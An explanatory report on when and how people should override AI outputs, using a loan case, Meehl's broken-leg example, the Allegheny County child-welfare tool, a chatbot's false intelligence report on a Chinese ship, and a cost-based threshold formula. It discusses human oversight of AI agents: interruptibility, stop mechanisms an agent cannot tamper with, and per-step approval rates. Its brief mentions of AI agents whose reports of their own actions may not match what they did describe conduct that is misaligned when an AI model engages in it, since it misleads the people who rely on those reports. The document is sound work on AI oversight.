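# Human authority to override AI models: when to reject a wrong result and how to define the right

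## What it means to override a model

To override an AI model is to decide that its output will not take effect, or will stop having effect, whether or not another result replaces it. Banks, hospitals, police forces and employment offices use models to score people, recommend what to do about them and sometimes decide their cases outright. Some organisations also let AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, act for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, observed in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear guidance on when people should intervene. Some operators do not know whether they may challenge an output.

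Suppose a woman who runs a bakery asks her bank for a loan of 20,000 euros, and the bank's credit model puts her in the highest risk band. Her file shows six years of accounts, no missed payments and an income of 4,200 euros a month. The loan officer opens the record that went into the model and finds that somebody dropped a zero and entered her income as 420.

The officer is the operator, the person who works with the model's output in a particular case. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the company that developed the credit model is the provider. The score is an obviously wrong result, meaning that the officer can show, by a check that does not rely on the model, that it is wrong or unsupported. In this case she has shown only that it is unsupported, since a corrected score might still be poor. Letting a wrong score stand would be a missed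 error, and rejecting a correct one because she likes the applicant would be a wrongful override. Once she rejects the score, the bank needs another way to decide the application, called the fallback, which might be her own assessment or a second run of the model on corrected data.

### Four kinds of output

What an override has to undo depends on what the model produced. A score is a number or a category, such as the risk band, and nothing happens until somebody uses it. A recommendation names a course of action, such as declining the loan. A decision takes effect by itself, for example when the bank's software sends the refusal letter overnight without an employee having looked at the file. An AI agent takes actions itself. It might write to the baker for more documents, query a credit register and close her application when she does not reply in time.

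*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited human supervision. This excludes systems that return an output for a person to act on, as well as reactive controls such as automatic emergency braking.

In practice, a recommendation can become a decision without anyone planning it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises deployers in such settings to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the output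 in 95 percent of cases.

Approval rates for AI agents are similar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which the company's coding agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, in which Anthropic defends dropping that default on several plans. High agreement is ambiguous evidence because most of the outputs may have been right, and neither percentage measures how many of the wrong ones people accepted.

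### Five ways to override

The loan case can take five turns, depending on how far the output has travelled and how many cases it affects.

| What the person does | In the loan case | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Disregards the output | The officer ignores the risk band and assesses the file herself | The wrong band is still in the record, where other software may use it |
| Replaces it | She corrects the income and enters a new band | Somebody may have to approve the new value |
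| Reverses it after it has taken effect | The bank withdraws the refusal letter and reopens the application | The baker may already have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms |
| Stops the system during a task | She halts an agent that is about to close the application | The steps the agent has already taken still stand |
| Suspends it for all cases | The bank takes the model out of use because its data import drops zeros | Earlier refusals stand until somebody reopens them |

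Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, arranges interventions by the mental effort they demand, with separate arrangements for running processes and for decisions on single cases. A driver whose car is parking itself can pause it while a group of small children walks past, or take the wheel and finish the manoeuvre. A plant operator warned that a pump is about to fail can reject the warning, or raise the threshold at which pressure fluctuations count as a defect. Herrmann distinguishes interventions from emergency stops and lasting reconfiguration because an intervention is always temporary and the automated system resumes afterwards. This report's definition of an override is broader and also includes suspension.

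Rejecting one warning about a pump affects that pump on one day, but a new warning threshold applies to every later reading for as long as it stays in place, including readings that nobody has examined. Similarly, a loan officer who may set aside one score should not assume that she may also change the bank's cut-off.

Stopping a model is also different from reversing what it has done, especially when the model is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It acknowledges that some actions are irreversible. Where reversal is possible and necessary, it assigns the task to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, who may be the deployer or a platform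 company and need not be the person who stopped the agent. Perez adds that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

Experienced users of AI agents seem to rely less on approving each step, but it is less clear how much more often they interrupt the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt it more often, while The Decoder, covering the same Anthropic research, writes that they do not intervene much more often.

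Suspending a model is the right response when the fault lies in its method rather than in a single case. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades using each school's past results, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Correcting one student's grade would have left the method in place for everybody else. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

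### Ability, permission and duty

"The officer can override the score" may mean three things. She may have the technical ability, because the software has a field where she can change the risk band. She may have permission, because the bank's rules allow her to use that field. Or she may have a duty, so that she does wrong if she sees the missing zero and leaves the score alone.

The ability, the permission and the duty to override can each exist without the others. If the override field is on the officer's screen but the bank reserves it for team leaders, she has the ability but not the permission. If the rules allow her to override but the software sends its refusals overnight, before she arrives, she can't use her permission in those cases. If she has both but no rule requires her to act, she can accept the score without consequence to herself, and the baker bears the loss. The officer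 is worst off when she has only the duty, as when the bank holds her responsible for every decision that leaves her desk but shows her only the risk band, not the income figure behind it.

Here, an override right is a written permission that specifies who may override which outputs, on what grounds and with whose approval. Holding the right does not make someone able to override an output, and it obliges them to do so only if the permission includes that duty.

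Workplace conditions can also keep people from using their formal authority to override a model. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do it. The EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

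Perez's example of the opposite situation comes from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. A marked stop button was within reach, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Anyone present was able and allowed to press the button, but doing so was no particular rider's job.

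Perez also tried to measure which element is missing when AI systems cause harm. In 972 of 1,213 incidents from a public database, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them, and in 126 the technology was missing. For agentic systems and physical harms, missing technology was more common than a lack of clear authority.

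These counts are rough. Two language models did the first coding, and they agreed in only about 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then resolved the differences. The database holds only publicly reported cases, and "somebody" includes courts and regulators as well as operators. Still, the result fits the Polish case better than the usual picture of a missing off-switch. Laws tend to start from that picture, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires a "stop" button or similar procedure.

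A person who has a duty to override a model must also be able to carry it out. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control and intentions that fit the role. The officer who never sees the income figure lacks epistemic access, however conscientious she is. Moral responsibility has similar conditions. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A bank that imposes the duty without the means to fulfill it can blame the officer for a wrong result, but it has not added a safeguard against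 one.

The common labels for human oversight don't always show whether a person has the authority to override a model. A human "in the loop" takes part in the system's decisions as they arise, a human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "in command" keeps ultimate authority over it. The first two labels describe a person's role in the process, but someone can hold that role without permission to do anything. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches these arrangements to levels of risk, with bank loans among its examples, and insists that overseers need real independence to question outputs. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about US federal agencies, complains that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement and still lack the time, information or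 institutional backing to challenge the system.

### Appeals and exceptions

An override comes from inside the organisation, whereas an appeal comes from the person affected, who asks the organisation or a court to look again. If the baker complains about her refusal, she is appealing, and the employee who then cancels the refusal is overriding the model. The two can also happen separately. Australia's "robodebt" system raised debts against welfare recipients by matching their reported income with tax data. Perez recounts that in 2019 a court set aside one recipient's debt after she had brought a case. By then the government had already stopped raising debts by the method at issue, in effect suspending it.

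An exception departs from the organisation's rules and need not involve any error by the model. Suppose the bank's policy limits loans to four times an applicant's annual income, and the software correctly refuses a request for five times. The officer may have good reasons to lend anyway, such as a signed contract that will double the bakery's sales, but she is disagreeing with the policy rather than correcting the model. Permission to override the model does not allow her to waive lending policy. If the bank records exceptions as overrides, it will also overestimate how often its model fails.

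### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a driver sees a sign saying the bridge ahead is closed but drives on because the navigation system shows the route as open. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term similarly, for over-reliance on an automated system despite contradictory information.

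In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured this tendency with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average. On six others it failed to give an alert when it should have. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for those who watched the instruments without an aid. A missing alert can therefore mislead people, as a wrong instruction can. A loan officer, for example, may skip a file because no warning appeared on it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 84%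 for those without it.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports the bias in both novices and experts and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to system failures during training reduced the bias, which is compatible with that conclusion because training could reduce the bias without preventing it.

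Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's outputs after seeing it err, even when the model is more accurate than the person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) give an everyday example in *Algorithm Aversion*. A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late will shrug off the mistake. If the navigation system had suggested the same detour, many drivers would hesitate to use it again.

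The three researchers tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts of students' success or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. The model forecast better than the humans in all five experiments. But across the experiments, people who had seen how it performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

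Automation bias produces missed errors, and algorithm aversion produces wrongful overrides. One mistake of either kind does not prove bias, because careful people also misjudge cases. The loan officer may accept the model's scores too readily before she finds the missing zero, then reject them too readily for some months afterwards. If a bank only tells its staff to be more critical of the model, it will probably get fewer missed errors but more wrongful overrides. Telling them to trust the model will probably have the opposite effect.

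Any deployer that wants people to overrule its models must decide when an operator should reject an output and how to define her right to do so. The first decision depends on what she can check and how much harm would result from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the output. The definition should tell an operator who finds an error, such as a missing zero, whether she may act on it, how far her authority extends and who decides the case next.

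## How to recognise an obviously wrong result

The loan officer found the missing zero by comparing the model's record with the baker's accounts, and she did not need to know how the credit model works. A colleague who repeated the comparison would have reached the same result. Any check that shows an output to be obviously wrong should be repeatable in this way, though it may take an hour of reading. "Obvious" refers to the strength of the proof, so an error can be obvious even if nobody notices it at first glance.

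Some checks prove that an output is false, while others, including the loan officer's, prove only that nothing supports it. The operator has a reason not to act on the output in either case, but learns something about the right answer only when the output is proved false.

### Six grounds for rejection

| Ground | Check that establishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output is impossible or contradicts itself | Redo the arithmetic, or compare the parts of the output with each other | The instalments in a repayment plan for 20,000 euros add up to 14,000 |
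| An input is wrong or missing | Compare the record that went into the model with the original document | A patient weighs 7 kg in the dosing software and 70 kg on the ward's scales |
| The case lies outside the population or period that the model covers | Compare the case with the provider's description of the training data and intended use | A hospital scores a six-year-old with a model whose training data cover only adults |
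| The model could not see a decisive fact | Confirm the fact, then confirm that it is absent from the model's inputs | The bakery burned down last night |
| The output conflicts with a binding rule | Read the rule and confirm that the case meets its conditions | Software closes a benefit claim before the claimant's legal deadline to reply has passed |
| A factual claim has no traceable source | Open the source and find the passage | A chatbot's memo relies on a judgment that is not in the court's register |

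An impossible output is the easiest to detect, because the operator can often recognise it from the output alone. An unlikely output may still be correct: on a scale from 1 to 20, a score of 20 may be surprising but right, while a score of 23 must be wrong. A contradiction shows that there is an error but not where it is. If the instalments don't add up to the loan, either the instalments or the total may be wrong.

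Zeros among the inputs are especially suspect, because some software writes a zero both when the true value is zero and when it has found no value. A wrong input is a reason to reject the result only if it affected the result. A wrong telephone number in the baker's record, for example, doesn't make her credit score any less accurate. If the officer can't tell whether a wrong input affected the score, she can correct the record and run the model again.

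A model's age alone is weak evidence that its result is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a tool that helps a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. The tool's training data end in July 2014, and the county began using it in August 2016. Every predictive model is used on cases newer than its training data, so a two-year gap is not a reason to reject a score. The operator has to name a change that makes the old cases a poor guide to the new one, such as a benefit reform that altered what an entry in a family's record means. Similarly, an unusual applicant may still belong to the population that the model covers.

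A binding rule can override an accurate output. Regulations required the Allegheny hotline to have certain calls investigated, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, and 19 percent of referrals fell under these regulations. A low risk score for such a call might have been a sound estimate, but the workers had no discretion to act on it. This applies only when the rule leaves no choice. If a rule only requires the operator to "take account of" something, she has to weigh it, but she may still accept the model's output.

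Tracing a factual claim means finding the passage that supports it. A link to a real document is not enough if the document does not contain the claim, and a summary by the chatbot that made the claim is not a second source. When an AI agent reports that it has emailed a baker, the evidence is the sent email, not the agent's report. If a search finds no supporting passage, the claim is unsupported, though it may still be true.

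### Meehl's broken leg

The classic example of a decisive fact that a model could not see comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. He used a broken leg in that book to explain when a person should nevertheless depart from the formula, and returned to it in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

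In the 1957 version, a sociologist wants to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. His equation uses the professor's age, academic field and introversion score, and gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor says that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and none occurred among the 750 people used to build and test it.

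The sociologist has no statistics on how often professors with broken legs go to the cinema, but he doesn't need them because he knows that a broken leg keeps people from moving about, which going to the cinema requires. The doctor has confirmed the break, the equation doesn't account for it, even indirectly, and it affects the outcome so strongly that the professor's age and introversion hardly matter.

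The fire at the bakery meets the same standard. The credit model has six years of accounts from before the bakery lost its oven, and the officer can confirm the fire by telephone. The baker's irregular monthly income may worry the officer, but it does not meet the standard. If the accounts went into the model, she would be counting the same fact twice. This is why the check has two parts. Operators probably neglect the second more often, because it requires knowing the model's inputs.

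Meehl worried that clinicians would claim too many exceptions to the formula. In 1957 he wrote that someone who disagrees with the formula should follow their own judgement if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". In 1954 he had argued that a clinician's feeling that a patient is different deserves weight only if a count shows that clinicians who have this feeling tend to be right. Anyone who searches a file for something special will find it. If a loan officer sees a decisive fact that the model lacks in 30 of every 100 applications, either the officer is mistaken about how decisive these facts are or the bank should be collecting them for the model.

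The presumption in favour of the formula has limits. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) justifies Meehl's result theoretically and identifies the conditions behind it. The problem must have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and predictions must be evaluated only on average. Credit scoring meets these conditions. A model can forecast better than a person over a thousand loans and still be plainly wrong about one, as in the bakery fire. A chatbot that writes a free-form report on a new question does not meet the conditions, because its possible answers are not a small set, and there may be no record of its average performance on such questions. Meehl's evidence therefore does not count against an operator who doubts the report.

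### Surprise, disagreement and fluent explanations

A surprising output is worth checking, but it is not necessarily wrong. A bank learns from a credit model mainly when the score differs from what the officer expected, so an officer who rejects every surprising score removes most of the model's value. Errors can also go unnoticed because nothing looks surprising. If the baker's income were recorded as 3,200 euros instead of 4,200, the figure would look normal but could still move the baker into a worse risk band.

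When the officer and the model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A second opinion helps only if it rests on different evidence. Two models that receive the baker's income through the same faulty import will agree, and so will two officers who have read only the risk band.

A wrong result is harder to reject when it comes with an explanation. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two recent studies of people who use chatbots. Researchers at Wharton found that users spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the chatbot even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default manner made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Language models write fluently whether or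 not the content is correct, so readers can't judge whether a result is right by how well it is written.

A poor explanation is not a good reason to reject a result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which very complicated explanations made people think a system was less accurate, and a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. A credit score may be sound even if its explanation is clumsy. An explanation is useful to an operator when it contains something she can check, such as "monthly income: 420 euros". She should check that statement against the file and ignore how well the rest reads.

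### The Allegheny County study

Few organisations later learn which of their model's outputs were wrong at the time, so there is little evidence on whether people recognise such errors in real work. Allegheny County is an exception because its tool had a fault and the county was open about it.

Hotline workers decide whether to screen a call in for investigation or screen it out. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child. The tool shows workers the highest risk score, from 1 to 20, that either model gives any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

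Some time after the launch, it emerged that the tool's database queries were returning zeros for some counts and yes-or-no indicators whose true values were not zero. A less serious discrepancy arose because the roles of the adults in a case sometimes changed as the case developed. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected inputs and examined whether the workers' decisions had followed the displayed score or the corrected one. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records because a referral can concern several children.

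The workers took the tool into account but did not follow the displayed score blindly. After the launch, they screened in 71 percent of cases whose correct score met the mandatory criterion, up from 58 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. They screened in 66 percent of all cases shown as mandatory, but 57 percent of those wrongly shown as mandatory. The difference between rightly and wrongly labelled cases was somewhat larger than these nine points, because the 66 percent includes the wrongly labelled ones.

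The difference was clearer where the fault had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They screened in children who met the mandatory criterion as often without the label as with it, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

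Workers corrected overstated risk less well. Outside the highest band of scores, they treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones, and even in that band they sent more than half of the wrongly labelled families to investigation. Not all of these investigations were mistakes, since a child whose correct score is 17 may well need a visit, and workers were supposed to consider more than the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a contrasting study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

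Several conditions probably helped the hotline workers. They heard the call, which the model did not. They could open the county's records, which held the correct family history even while the tool was reading zeros, and they had time to look. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. They are also unsure whether displaying the model's inputs next to the score would have helped. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

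The study is retrospective, so the researchers could not vary these conditions one at a time to see which mattered. It also cannot show what the workers were thinking. Someone who weighs a score alongside the call and the records will depart from it most often when it is badly wrong, even if they never suspect a fault. So although the workers' decisions compensated for many wrong scores, the study does not show that any worker could have proved a particular score wrong, which an obviously wrong result requires.

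The recalculated score is also an imperfect yardstick, because even with correct data, the model only makes a prediction about the child. The investigations offer some independent support for the score. In the band from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15 percent of the others. But they visited only the families the hotline sent them, so these figures don't cover the families it screened out.

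A randomised trial could answer some of these questions, but it would require giving hotline workers false scores for real allegations of child abuse. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by using hypothetical calls, but workers may respond to those differently.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when the people who act on a claim see only the finished document. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that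 a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays CNN's report, the error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced the false identification. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

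A source check could have stopped the claim at three points. The analyst could have searched the material on the manifest for the passage that identified the cargo as nuclear components. A reviewer could have asked for that passage before the report went out, and the commanders' staff could have asked for it before any aircraft took off. As far as the published accounts show, nobody looked closely until the boarding was near.

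The mixture of sources made the check more necessary and probably more work. The chatbot might have taken its claim from the manifest, an intercepted message or a public web page, or it might have combined true statements into a false one. Suppose a manifest lists industrial pumps and a news article mentions that a weapons programme buys such pumps. Neither source shows that these pumps are for the programme. A list of the documents the chatbot consulted would not reveal this gap, so the analyst would have to check whether any of them supports the conclusion itself.

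The report's appearance then concealed the problem. It was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, says that military officials trust standard intelligence reports. They presumably trust the format because analysts normally check the content before using it, but here AI produced the format without that checking. Officials discovered only on closer examination that AI had generated the content. If the report had named the chatbot as the source of the cargo claim, they would have known what to verify first.

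The analyst shares responsibility with others. CNN's sources described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community and said analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster. Some thought junior analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. The Maritime Executive adds that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is not known which checks the military applied before the report circulated, or whether the analyst knew of the error, but The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst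 did not detect it. The Pentagon has not commented. All of these outlets draw on CNN, so their reports do not independently confirm the story.

The hotline workers and the commanders differed most in what they could see. A worker in Allegheny County had the call and the family's records when the score appeared, whereas the commanders had a conclusion in a familiar layout, and someone else had the evidence. The comparison is loose, since the Allegheny study covers thousands of ordinary decisions and the ship is a single case that became news because it nearly ended in disaster. People also eventually caught the chatbot's error, through a source check they could have done from the start.

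### Present facts and predictions

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where people can in principle know the truth, from forecasting, where every predictor, human or machine, will make some mistakes. Identifying the ship's cargo was a diagnosis, because the cargo was already in the hold when the chatbot misidentified it, though finding out what it was might have required a better document or an inspection. Predicting whether a child will have to leave home in the coming months is a forecast, and no document contains the answer. People can be expected to notice when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but they are much less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which defendants will appear in court.

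An operator can therefore seldom show that a forecast is wrong, but she can often show that it was based on a mistake. The Allegheny scores were forecasts, but the zeros behind them concerned past events that a worker could look up. The officer doesn't know whether the baker will repay, but she knows that the baker doesn't earn 420 euros a month. Five of the six grounds concern something present or past, such as an input, a rule or a source. Only the broken leg lets her reject a forecast because of what it predicts, and even then she needs a present fact that makes the outcome nearly certain.

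De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly examined diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly examined forecasts. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people tend to accept a machine's errors in tasks where they could have proved them, and to reject its outputs when they have no way to prove an error. An operator who wants to correct for this should concentrate on checking outputs against the record, the rule and the source, and be slower to reject a forecast. How certain she needs to be before overriding depends on how much harm would follow from wrongly accepting the result or wrongly rejecting it.

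### Obvious at the time or only afterwards

Suppose the officer accepts a corrected score that puts the baker's risk of default at 10 percent, and eight months later the baker defaults. This does not show that the score was wrong, though the officer's manager may feel that anyone could have seen the default coming. About one in ten borrowers with a 10 percent risk will default, so it would take many cases to show that the model is wrong. If it assigns a 10 percent risk to 200 borrowers, about 20 of them should default. If 60 do, the model is badly wrong about this group.

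Hindsight also distorts judgements about present facts. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" after officials had traced the claim, but the commanders who first read it had an alarming statement in an ordinary format. To decide whether the error was obvious to them, an investigator would need to know which records they could have opened that day, what those records would have shown and how long the search would have taken. None of this is public. In Allegheny County, the recalculated scores did not exist when the workers made their decisions, so it would be unfair to treat every departure from them as an error the workers should have seen.

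A good outcome doesn't show that an override was justified, either. If the officer rejects a high-risk score because she likes the applicant, and the applicant repays every instalment, the override was still a guess. The bank can tell a guess from a justified override only if she recorded what she had checked, and what she found, before anyone knew how the loan would turn out.

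## How sure an operator must be before overriding

An operator can be certain that a repayment plan is wrong if its instalments don't add up to the loan, but she is usually less sure than that. Even when one of the six grounds for rejection applies, she may know only that the output is unsupported, and it could still be right. How probable an error must be before she overrides depends on how much harm would come from rejecting a correct output and from accepting a wrong one.

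Suppose the credit model recommends refusing the baker's loan, but the officer suspects that the baker would repay. Accepting a wrong refusal would cost the bank 1,500 euros in interest, while overriding a correct one would cost it 12,000 euros when the baker defaults. The second loss is eight times the first, so the officer should override only if the refusal is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as right, which means being at least 89 percent sure that it is wrong.

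When the model recommends granting a loan, the losses are reversed. A missed error costs 12,000 euros and a wrongful override costs 1,500, so an 11 percent chance that the recommendation is wrong is enough to justify overriding it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) allows for this difference in its simulation of AI-assisted diagnosis, where users can set a less strict threshold for accepting a positive reading than for accepting a negative one.

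### The rule

An override is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the loss it can be expected to cause. It prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the replacement is right. It causes one if the output was right. Four quantities therefore matter:

- P is the probability that the output is wrong, given what the operator has seen.
- M is the cost of a missed error.
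- W is the cost of a wrongful override.
- r is the chance that the replacement is right when the model is wrong.

The operator should override when

P × r × M > (1 − P) × W

Solving for P gives the threshold:

P > W / (W + r × M)

If the replacement is always right when the model is wrong, r is 1 and the threshold is W / (W + M). For the refused loan, that is 12,000 / 13,500, or 89 percent.

Medical researchers proposed the same formula in the 1970s as a rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with W gives the override threshold. Doctors have not used the model widely, according to the paper, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from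 the ones they apply in practice.

With a yes-or-no output, r is 1, because rejecting a wrong "no" leaves only "yes". With more options, the operator can be right to reject the output and still choose a wrong replacement. Suppose a nurse may change the urgency category that software gives a patient, and she picks the right one in 60 percent of the cases the software gets wrong. If both mistakes are equally harmful, her threshold is 1 / 1.6, or about 63 percent, rather than 50 percent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related problem in the US food-assistance programme, where AI flags possible payment errors for people to correct. When reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors flagged to them instead of all, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target through AI-only review fell from 21 to 17.

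The fallback also affects W. When the loan officer finds the missing zero, she can rerun the model on the correct income. If the score stays the same, the bank has lost perhaps 5 euros of her time. Since a missed error costs 1,500 euros, the threshold is about a third of one percent. She can therefore reject an unsupported score without showing that it is false, provided that she replaces it with a corrected score and not her own guess.

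### How much a warning sign proves

An operator's estimate of P should start from how often the model is wrong and then move according to what she has noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the move:

P / (1 − P) = e / (1 − e) × L

Here e is the model's error rate, and L is how many times as often the warning sign appears with wrong outputs as with right ones. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 before the operator looks at the case. Suppose a sign appears with 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones, so L is 8. The odds rise to 8 to 19, and P is about 30 percent. The output is still more likely to be right, because right outputs are so common that a tenth of them outnumber all the wrong ones.

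An operator's disagreement with the model is a sign that the model may be wrong, but often a weak one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People initially disagreed with it in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21 percent of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13 percent. People were therefore only about twice as likely to disagree when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and disagreement raised the probability of an AI error from 23 percent to about 38 percent. People kept their own answer in about two thirds of the disagreements in which the AI was right. These averages imply that only about 43 percent of the advice they rejected was wrong, which is too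 low if rejecting correct advice is as harmful as accepting wrong advice.

The better the model, the stronger the evidence an override needs. With r at 1, the sign must be more than (1 − e)/e × W/M times as common with wrong outputs as with right ones:

| Model's error rate | L needed if both mistakes cost the same | L needed if a missed error costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.4 |
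| 5% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |

At 0.4, the operator needs no warning sign to override. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong and a missed error does that much harm, overriding every output would do less harm than accepting them all, so the deployer should not rely on the model for such cases.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses mathematically when a human limit improves an algorithm's decisions. In its main example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, and the station manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. A fixed cap usually adds nothing if the software's prices keep getting closer to the best price as it collects data. But the cap can help, even with plenty of data, if the software doesn't account for the competitor, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from corrupted records. A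 manager who can identify such a fault has much better evidence for overriding the software than one who only thinks $5.10 is too high.

### Two reviewers

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 medical scans "no disease", and 500 of these labels are wrong. An override sends the patient to a specialist. Reviewer A overrides 80 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones. Reviewer B is more reluctant and overrides 40 percent of the wrong labels and 1 percent of the right ones.

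| | No overrides | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 950 | 95 |
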